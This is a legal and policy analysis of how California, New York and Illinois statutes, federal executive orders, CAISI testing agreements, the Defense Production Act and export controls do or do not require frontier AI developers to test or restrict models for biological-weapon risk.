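The bill was broader than California's act in one respect, because it did not require a frontier model to be general-purpose. Any AI model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. The bill would therefore have covered a protein model trained at that scale, though no biological model comes close to it today. The bill also covered smaller models that a developer trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

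### How the deployment bar would have worked

Suppose a developer's own tests had shown that a new model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and outside testers had found easy ways around its filters. If the company had released the model anyway, the attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, which would have mattered more to a large company because a judge could have ordered the model off the market.

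Such a case would have been hard to win. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a court would probably have weighed the likelihood and severity of the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of better safeguards, as courts do in negligence cases. The public evidence on likelihood, including the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, is inconclusive.

The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for harm that other people caused with its model. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm, and the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. Someone other than the developer would almost always carry out a biological attack. Releasing a capable model might make an attack more likely without making it probable, so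 the last condition could have defeated many of the cases the bar seemed designed for.

The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* raised a different objection, that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. A judge would have made that decision, and the attorney general would only have brought the case. But the threat of a lawsuit can delay a release, and a developer could not have known in advance which risks would count as unreasonable. Gounardes, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. But regulators write car safety standards in advance and in technical detail, while this bill would have left courts to work out the standard case by case.

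### How New York dropped the bar

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Hochul's approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, set out the agreed changes and ended: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* that the enacted text did not yet contain those changes. Legislators introduced the amendment in January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

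The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it. The new article contains neither the deployment bar nor the duty to implement appropriate safeguards. The only related language is in the findings, where the legislature expresses the hope that developers will take due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. Such findings can help a court interpret a statute but do not create a duty.

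The version signed in December was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and the New York State Bar Association's *BLS EOY Wrap Up 2025* (2026) also gave March as the effective date. Hochul signed the amendment postponing the act on 27 March, eight days after that date. On a literal reading of these dates, New York therefore had a release control covering biological weapons for about a week. The control seems to have had no practical effect, and it will not return, because the old article is now due to take effect on the same day that the new article replaces it.

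Some descriptions of the RAISE Act are still based on the text Hochul signed in December 2025 and don't fit the law that takes effect in January 2027. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Deterrence by Resilience*, the Belfer Center's August report, that developers must implement safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* summarises the act as prohibiting deployments that pose such risks.

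### What the final RAISE Act requires

The final RAISE Act adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including their thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and their reference to expert-level help with a biological weapon. Its casualty threshold is more than 50 people, down from at least 100 in the June bill.

New York, like California, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a model. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The attorney general could use New York's wording to challenge a framework that covered biological testing in a single vague sentence. The developer would still choose the tests and thresholds.

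A developer that breaks the act, including by not following its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the June bill. The act no longer provides for injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The attorney general might therefore still seek a court order under the state's general business statutes, as California has done in its case against OpenAI.

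A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the act. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office can also make regulations, and the act specifically allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could therefore ask for much more detailed accounts of biological testing.

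It probably could not restore the ban on releasing risky models by regulation. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a public health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A regulation restoring the ban would be especially vulnerable because the legislature enacted the ban and then removed it.

The final act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company with no biological safeguards could file one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The duty to file takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, though the office may accept filings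 earlier. The November 2026 date sometimes given for registration does not appear in the statute.

### Illinois' annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same biological-weapon wording as the California and New York laws. Large developers must have a framework and comply with it from 1 January 2028.

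A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The audit section sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

The auditor examines compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework duty, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false statements. The auditor's report must include:

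- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties
- the audit's methods and the information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

### Does the auditor judge the biological safeguards?

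The act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework's biological safeguards are good enough. If a developer commits in its framework to having virologists test each new model and then skips the test, the auditor should report a material deviation. But the auditor can report full compliance for a developer that commits only to having two staff biologists review a checklist, as long as they do so.

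The framework must cover how the developer reviews "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model. The auditor would check that the developer carried out this review as the framework described, but would not have to agree with the developer's conclusion about whether the mitigations are adequate.

The audited section includes the ban on false statements, which gives the auditor a better way to examine the safeguards themselves. Suppose a company publicly claims that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with dangerous pathogens. An auditor who takes the ban seriously would want to see the test results behind that claim, and would have to report a material deviation if they showed that the claim was false and the company had no reasonable basis for making it. The auditor has much less to check if a company makes no specific claims about its filters.

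The auditor may not be able to run those tests independently. The act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not mention access to the model. A developer could argue that checking compliance requires only records, though an auditor could reply that some promises, such as keeping a filter active, are impossible to verify without testing the system.

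### Who may audit and who sees the report

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act does not require expertise in biology, and it creates no licence or list of approved firms. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

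According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified the bill's terms on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Anthropic. Anthropic will presumably be one of the companies audited, which is a reason to read the clauses on access closely, though it doesn't make the company's suggestions bad.

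Those clauses let a developer require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. Some secrecy about pathogens is sensible, as with redactions in California, but these restrictions could make it harder for the auditor to build a well-documented case against the company.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The attorney general and the agency can each ask for access to the report, but the act still lets the developer redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act also exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one in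 some cases, perhaps during an investigation.

### What happens after a bad audit

The audit has no pass mark, and the audit section does not require a developer to withdraw a model, pause a release or repeat the audit after a critical report. The main consequence is that the attorney general receives a document listing material deviations. Only the attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

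A developer can also satisfy the Illinois act by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state agency has designated. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the standard must match or exceed the Illinois rules on incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits. The standard can be a federal law or federal guidance, and a developer that chose to comply through guidance and then failed to meet it would violate Illinois law. New York has a similar provision, limited to incident reporting.

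### Are audits better than disclosure?

Cooley (2026), another law firm, described the Illinois act as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. This matters because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept its promises. In California, the attorney general is likely to learn of a skipped virology test only if an employee reports it. In Illinois, an auditor with a right to see the records will check them every year, which gives staff a reason to keep proper records and run the promised tests.

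An audit might catch a failure like Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon classifiers on contractor traffic. If Anthropic had promised in a compliance framework to run filters on that traffic, an auditor could have found the problem by comparing the promise with system logs, without knowing any virology. An auditor who read only the written policies would have missed it. The act leaves this choice of method largely to the auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety auditing is too new to have many settled standards.

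Auditors' competence is a more serious concern on scientific questions. An auditor can easily confirm that a novice trial took place, but judging whether it had enough participants, or whether the tasks resembled real weapons work, takes specialist knowledge that the act does not require. Legislators could have required biologists on the audit team, but few people understand both pathogens and frontier models, and some of them already test models for the developers. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a paid testing contract would disqualify those testers from auditing the same developer.

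Auditors are also less independent than the ban on financial interests suggests. An auditor hired every year may hope to be hired again, and the act does not require developers to change auditors. Few companies meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, so losing one client could badly hurt a specialist firm. The audit section does not assign any public body to inspect auditors' work. California's registry of AI auditors, due in 2029, may impose some discipline on firms that work in both states.

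California's act already gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, and audits may strengthen it. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company that promised little could publish a clean report despite weak safeguards, and many readers would take the report as evidence that the model is safe.

On balance, the audit is a good check on whether promised safeguards exist, but not on whether they are sufficient. Under the six-question test, the Illinois act will qualify as an AI biosecurity control in 2028 because of the duty to comply with the framework. An audit alone would not be enough, because it does not require the developer to test or restrict a model. It does strengthen the duty to comply by making a breach more likely to be discovered.

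### The three state laws compared

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legal force? | State statute | State statute, as amended in March 2026 | State statute |
| Binds AI developers? | Yes, mainly those with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, with an exemption for academic research at New York universities | Same thresholds |
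| Reaches biological risk? | Yes, through the definition of catastrophic risk | Yes, same wording | Yes, same wording |
| More than disclosure? | Yes, developers must follow their own framework | Yes, same duty | Yes, same duty, plus an annual compliance audit |
| Enforcer and maximum penalty? | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
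| In force on 4 December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, disclosure statements start 1 January 2027; framework and audit start 1 January 2028 |

Of the three laws, only California's is a binding AI biosecurity control today. The difference in effective dates may matter less in practice than it appears to, because a large developer covered by all three laws already needs a framework for California and could use much of it in the other two states.

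Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, counted Illinois in July as the third state to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Their count does not cover any such laws passed since then, or any narrower laws on biological tools. Colorado's 2024 AI statute, which commentators sometimes group with these laws, concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Illinois act reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities there cannot add stricter rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

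## Federal executive orders on testing AI models

No executive order in force on 4 December 2026 appears to require a developer to test an AI model for biological risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest. It required developers to report test results, including those on biological weapons, to the Commerce Department, but it did not require them to pass a test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, is voluntary for developers and covers only cyber capabilities.

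### How Executive Order 14110 worked

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to bind private companies. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry toward national defence. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them, and Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

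Section 705 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the president to demand information and reports, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail, or both, according to PolicyRisk. The general federal sentencing statute can raise the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. That is still small for a frontier developer, but a criminal conviction would harm the company more than the fine.

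Section 4.2 of the order, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report regularly on:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber security around it
- who held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and the safety measures the company took.

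Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, the order required a company to report the results of any tests it had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) accurately described the duty as sharing the details of safety tests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, went further and described section 4.2 as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements". The order's wording supports a reporting requirement better than a testing requirement, because a company that had run no biological tests could apparently comply by reporting that. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance was more ambiguous, because it referred to a model's performance in "relevant" tests and could be read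 to assume that the company had run them.

The order did not set a test result that a model had to achieve before release. A developer could report that its model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen and release it the next day. Under the six-question test, the order had legal force and covered biological risk, but its requirement was to disclose test results, so it was not a binding AI biosecurity control.

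### Two compute thresholds

The order focused on "dual-use foundation models". The definition, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Under the order's interim compute thresholds, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

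The order was better suited to biology than the later state laws, mainly because it had a lower threshold, while those laws set a single threshold of 10^26. Evo 2, the DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, illustrates how much difference this makes.

A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, the units of data the model learns from, and then by six. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

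6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's estimated training compute is about 22 times the order's biological threshold and a forty-fifth of the general threshold. A model of the same size would have to train on about 417 trillion tokens to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations. The formula is an approximation designed for language models, which have a different architecture from Evo 2, but an error large enough to move Evo 2 across either threshold is very unlikely.

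A smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the reporting threshold. Whether its developers had to report it would have depended on how they counted training compute.

Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data as a voluntary safeguard. If the order had still been in force, they might have had to report any biological weapons tests they had run, though the order referred to "companies" and the Arc Institute is a nonprofit. The order would not have required them to filter the data or restrict access to the weights.

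The low compute threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, would have covered the largest ones but missed many smaller ones, including some trained specifically on pathogens. ProteinMPNN, a useful tool that proposes amino acid sequences to fit a given protein shape, has fewer than two million parameters and falls far below the threshold. The requirement would still have given the government some information about a kind of model that the state laws leave out entirely.

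### The proposed reporting rule and the revocation

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. In January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed making this reporting routine.

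The proposal would have added AI to the bureau's existing regulations on surveys of the defence industry. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-team results, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession*. The proposal seems to have dropped the lower biological threshold, since a company would have had to report only if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. If so, it would not have covered Evo 2.

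Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, according to FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), less than a month before the presidential election. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. On 20 January 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, and three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it.

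No reporting duty under the 2023 order appears to survive. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, and a proposed rule creates no duty, even if the agency never formally withdraws it. Section 705 survives because it is part of a statute, which a president cannot revoke. A future president could therefore order similar reports without new legislation, as long as the act remained in force.

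### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. The order he signed on 2 June was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). One objection from companies was that the longer government review in an earlier plan would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

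The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a two-stage process. First, agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Second, agencies design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a covered model and help choose which trusted partners get it early.

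The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those other partners, and the public release might come weeks after that. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The order does not require the developer to wait for the government's findings or to act on them.

A model's biological capabilities do not affect whether it becomes a covered model, even if it could guide a novice through growing a virus. A general-purpose model might qualify because of its hacking ability, and its developer could then let officials test its biological knowledge too, but the order does not provide for such testing. A specialised DNA or protein model would almost certainly never qualify.

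Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". The clause prevents an agency from citing section 3 as authority to block a release, but section 5(a) expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government issued an order against Anthropic under export control law.

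Some parts of Executive Order 14409 have consequences, but none is a biological control. The order directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue "Binding Operational Directives", which bind federal civilian agencies but not AI developers. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal statutes.

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the voluntary framework. Any framework written under section 3 of the order would remain voluntary, because an agency cannot use the order to claim a power the order withholds. A Congressional Research Service survey of AI and biosecurity policy, updated on 16 November, mentions no newer order that requires biological testing of models. The latest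 federal measure it describes is the DNA synthesis screening policy of 5 November.

### What CAISI's agreements oblige

The federal government tests models for biological risk, but with the developers' consent. In August 2024, the body that is now CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. They also covered joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. When the Commerce Secretary renamed the body CAISI in June 2025, he listed biosecurity among the risks it would study.

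The agreements did not get their force from Executive Order 14110, so revoking the order did not cancel them. Such agreements can create obligations about confidentiality, the security of a model during testing and the use of results. If an agreement is written as a contract, a party that breaks those terms might face a legal claim.

CAISI has no general statutory power to make a developer sign a testing agreement or to stop a release after a bad result. If its testers find that a model's biological filters are easy to bypass, they can tell the developer and recommend a fix. The developer has good reasons to listen, including its reputation and its hopes of selling to the government, but CAISI cannot fine it for ignoring the recommendation and releasing the model anyway.

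California's SB 53 could make this voluntary testing compulsory for a company that promised, in the framework it publishes under that law, to have CAISI test each new model for biological risk.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

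The accord is not a statute, a regulation or an order issued under delegated power, and it does not set terms for a federal purchase or grant. A company that dropped its auditor would therefore face political embarrassment and perhaps pressure from investors, but no penalty under the accord.

In July 2023, seven AI companies had already promised the Biden White House that they would have their systems tested before release, including for biosecurity risks. Those promises were more specific about biology than a promise to have internal controls, but equally voluntary.

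The accord could still have indirect effects. Laws against deception may apply to false claims of compliance, and the auditors could find problems that a company would prefer not to know about. But the company could lawfully withdraw from the accord, announce its withdrawal, and run no biological tests.

### Could a president compel biological testing without Congress?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives a president a plausible way to demand the results of biological tests that a company has already run. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand information if the inquiry is within their authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A request for existing red-team results could easily meet the last two conditions, but it is less clear whether the inquiry would fall within the authority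 the Act grants.

The power in section 705 must serve "the enforcement or the administration" of the act, according to PocketLaw's *Section 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. In 2003, Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence, as the amendment notes on CustomsMobile show. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used that purpose to justify its 2024 proposal, arguing that national defence required AI models that could withstand cyberattacks and had limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors.

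That argument is fairly strong for a model the armed forces might use, since they need to know whether it is reliable. It is weaker for testing whether a consumer chatbot can coach a novice in virology. The government could answer that defence includes protection against biological attack, so it needs to know which products could help an attacker. A company could reply that this reading would let the government use a power to study industrial capacity to investigate any dangerous product.

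Ordering a company to run new tests goes further than ordering it to hand over information it already has. Suppose a president ordered every frontier developer to repeat the 2025 laboratory trial with its latest model and report the results. The government would stress that section 705 covers such information as the president considers "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". The company would argue that a power to obtain information does not include a power to make it conduct an eight-week experiment. Companies sometimes have to compile new figures to answer a government survey, but a wet-lab trial is a much larger task.

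The government might do better to run the tests itself. Section 705 allows inspection of a company's "premises or property", and a model on a company's servers is arguably its property. Officials could demand access to the model and ask it their own virology questions. No court appears to have decided whether inspecting property includes operating an AI model, and a company would certainly object that the inspection put its trade secrets at risk.

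Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to rely on ambitious readings of old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. A permanent system of compulsory testing for the whole industry would probably be significant enough to fall under *West Virginia*, though a one-off request for test results might not be.

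Section 705 lets the government learn about a danger but does not let it prohibit a product. A developer that complied with a demand under the section could still release its model, and the president would need another source of authority to restrict the release.

Title I of the act is not an obvious substitute. The government could place a priority order for testing, and a company that already sells such services would generally have to accept it. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, and buying a test does not stop anyone from releasing a model. Title I also lets the president control the distribution of materials, but only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. Software that anyone can copy at almost no cost is a poor fit for that test, and the power is meant to get scarce goods to where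 they are needed, not to keep dangerous ones off the market.

These limits suggest that a president could probably compel reports of existing biological tests and might be able to compel access for government testers, but could not use section 705 to block a release. Bills in Congress that would require testing would avoid most of these disputes about statutory authority.

### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

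The argument also depends on the act staying in force, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, but it lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026.

Congress moved that date to 11 December 2026 in section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the act on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so there was no gap at the end of the month. In late October he announced that he would use the Defense Production Act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. In November, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500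 manufacturers on the barriers to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

On 4 December 2026, the act has one week left in force, and no further renewal appears to have passed. The annual defence authorisation bill, which carried an earlier extension, was still unresolved in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but as of August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

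H.R. 7688 would limit the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But it would also expand the definition of national defence to emphasise public health events, which could make it easier to argue that a study of AI and pathogens serves the act's purpose.

If the act lapsed on 11 December, the government could argue that section 705 continued, because the section gives the president its powers while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include section 705 among the four provisions exempt from the expiry date. The two might be reconciled by reading section 705 as letting officials keep investigating matters that arose while the act was in force. A new programme of reports on AI and biology would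 be harder to defend, because the government would have to explain which part of an expired act it was administering.

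## Export controls on AI models and biological equipment

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch cut off access to an AI model, which section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order concerned hacking, and Commerce lifted it 18 days later. No standing export rule appears to require a licence for an AI model based on its biological capabilities. The rules on biology cover pathogens, certain laboratory machines, the know-how to make either, and help for anyone known to be building a biological weapon.

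### How export licensing works

The act is the legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations govern goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so emailing a protocol abroad can be an export.

A US company works through the regulations in roughly this order:

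1. Do the regulations cover the item at all? They cover most things that are in the United States or come from it, but exclude published information.
2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry describes an item and gives the reasons for controlling it, which determine the countries that need a licence. Ebola virus is on the list, and ordinary glassware is not.
3. Who will receive the item, and what will they do with it? Even an unlisted item needs a licence if it is going to certain restricted parties or weapons programmes.
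4. Has BIS told the company that it needs a licence anyway?

If the company needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which usually consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals. A Boston laboratory that taught a visiting Chinese scientist an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin might need the same licence as one that sent the method to Beijing.

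BIS takes the last step by sending a company an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS does not have to invite comments first, and a company cannot sue on the usual ground that the agency acted arbitrarily. The company has to argue that BIS exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder.

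The civil penalty for violating export controls is up to $300,000 per violation, which BIS adjusts upward for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can impose this penalty without proving intent. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. If a court treated an AI service's 1,000 foreign customers as 1,000 violations, the unadjusted maximum civil penalty would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

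### The rules on biological weapons

Two parts of the regulations apply to biological weapons anywhere in the world. The first requires a licence to export any covered item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, develop, produce, stockpile or use a chemical or biological weapon. The second requires US persons (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States) to get a licence for any service they know may assist such a weapon, even if they export nothing.

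The second rule matters especially for AI because it applies whether or not using a model counts as an export. Suppose a foreign group pays for an American company's protein design service and tells the support desk that it wants a toxin to use as a weapon. The company would need a licence to keep helping, and BIS would almost certainly refuse one. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a court can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A company that found a user apparently doing weapons work and left the account open would therefore take a serious legal risk.

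These rules pass the six-question test. They have legal force, apply to AI suppliers as to everyone else, name biological weapons, and restrict access. But they are narrow because they depend on what the supplier knows about a particular user, and they do not require the supplier to test its model or investigate its customers. Serving other worrying customers can be lawful. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Sen. Wyden, senators complained that US companies could still legally provide support services to military, security and intelligence users in China.

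### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

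The letter did not prohibit American customers from using the models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that Anthropic's business customers might likewise have to stop their foreign staff from using any internal tool that sent requests to a controlled model. The law firm called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

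Commerce did not publish the letter, and lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security thought that BIS had probably used its authority over weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg then published the letter on 16 June, and it cited two other provisions, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela
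- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). "Unacceptable risk" is the regulation's standard. Lutnick did not explain in the letter what those users might do with the models or give evidence for the risk.

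### Was the order about biology?

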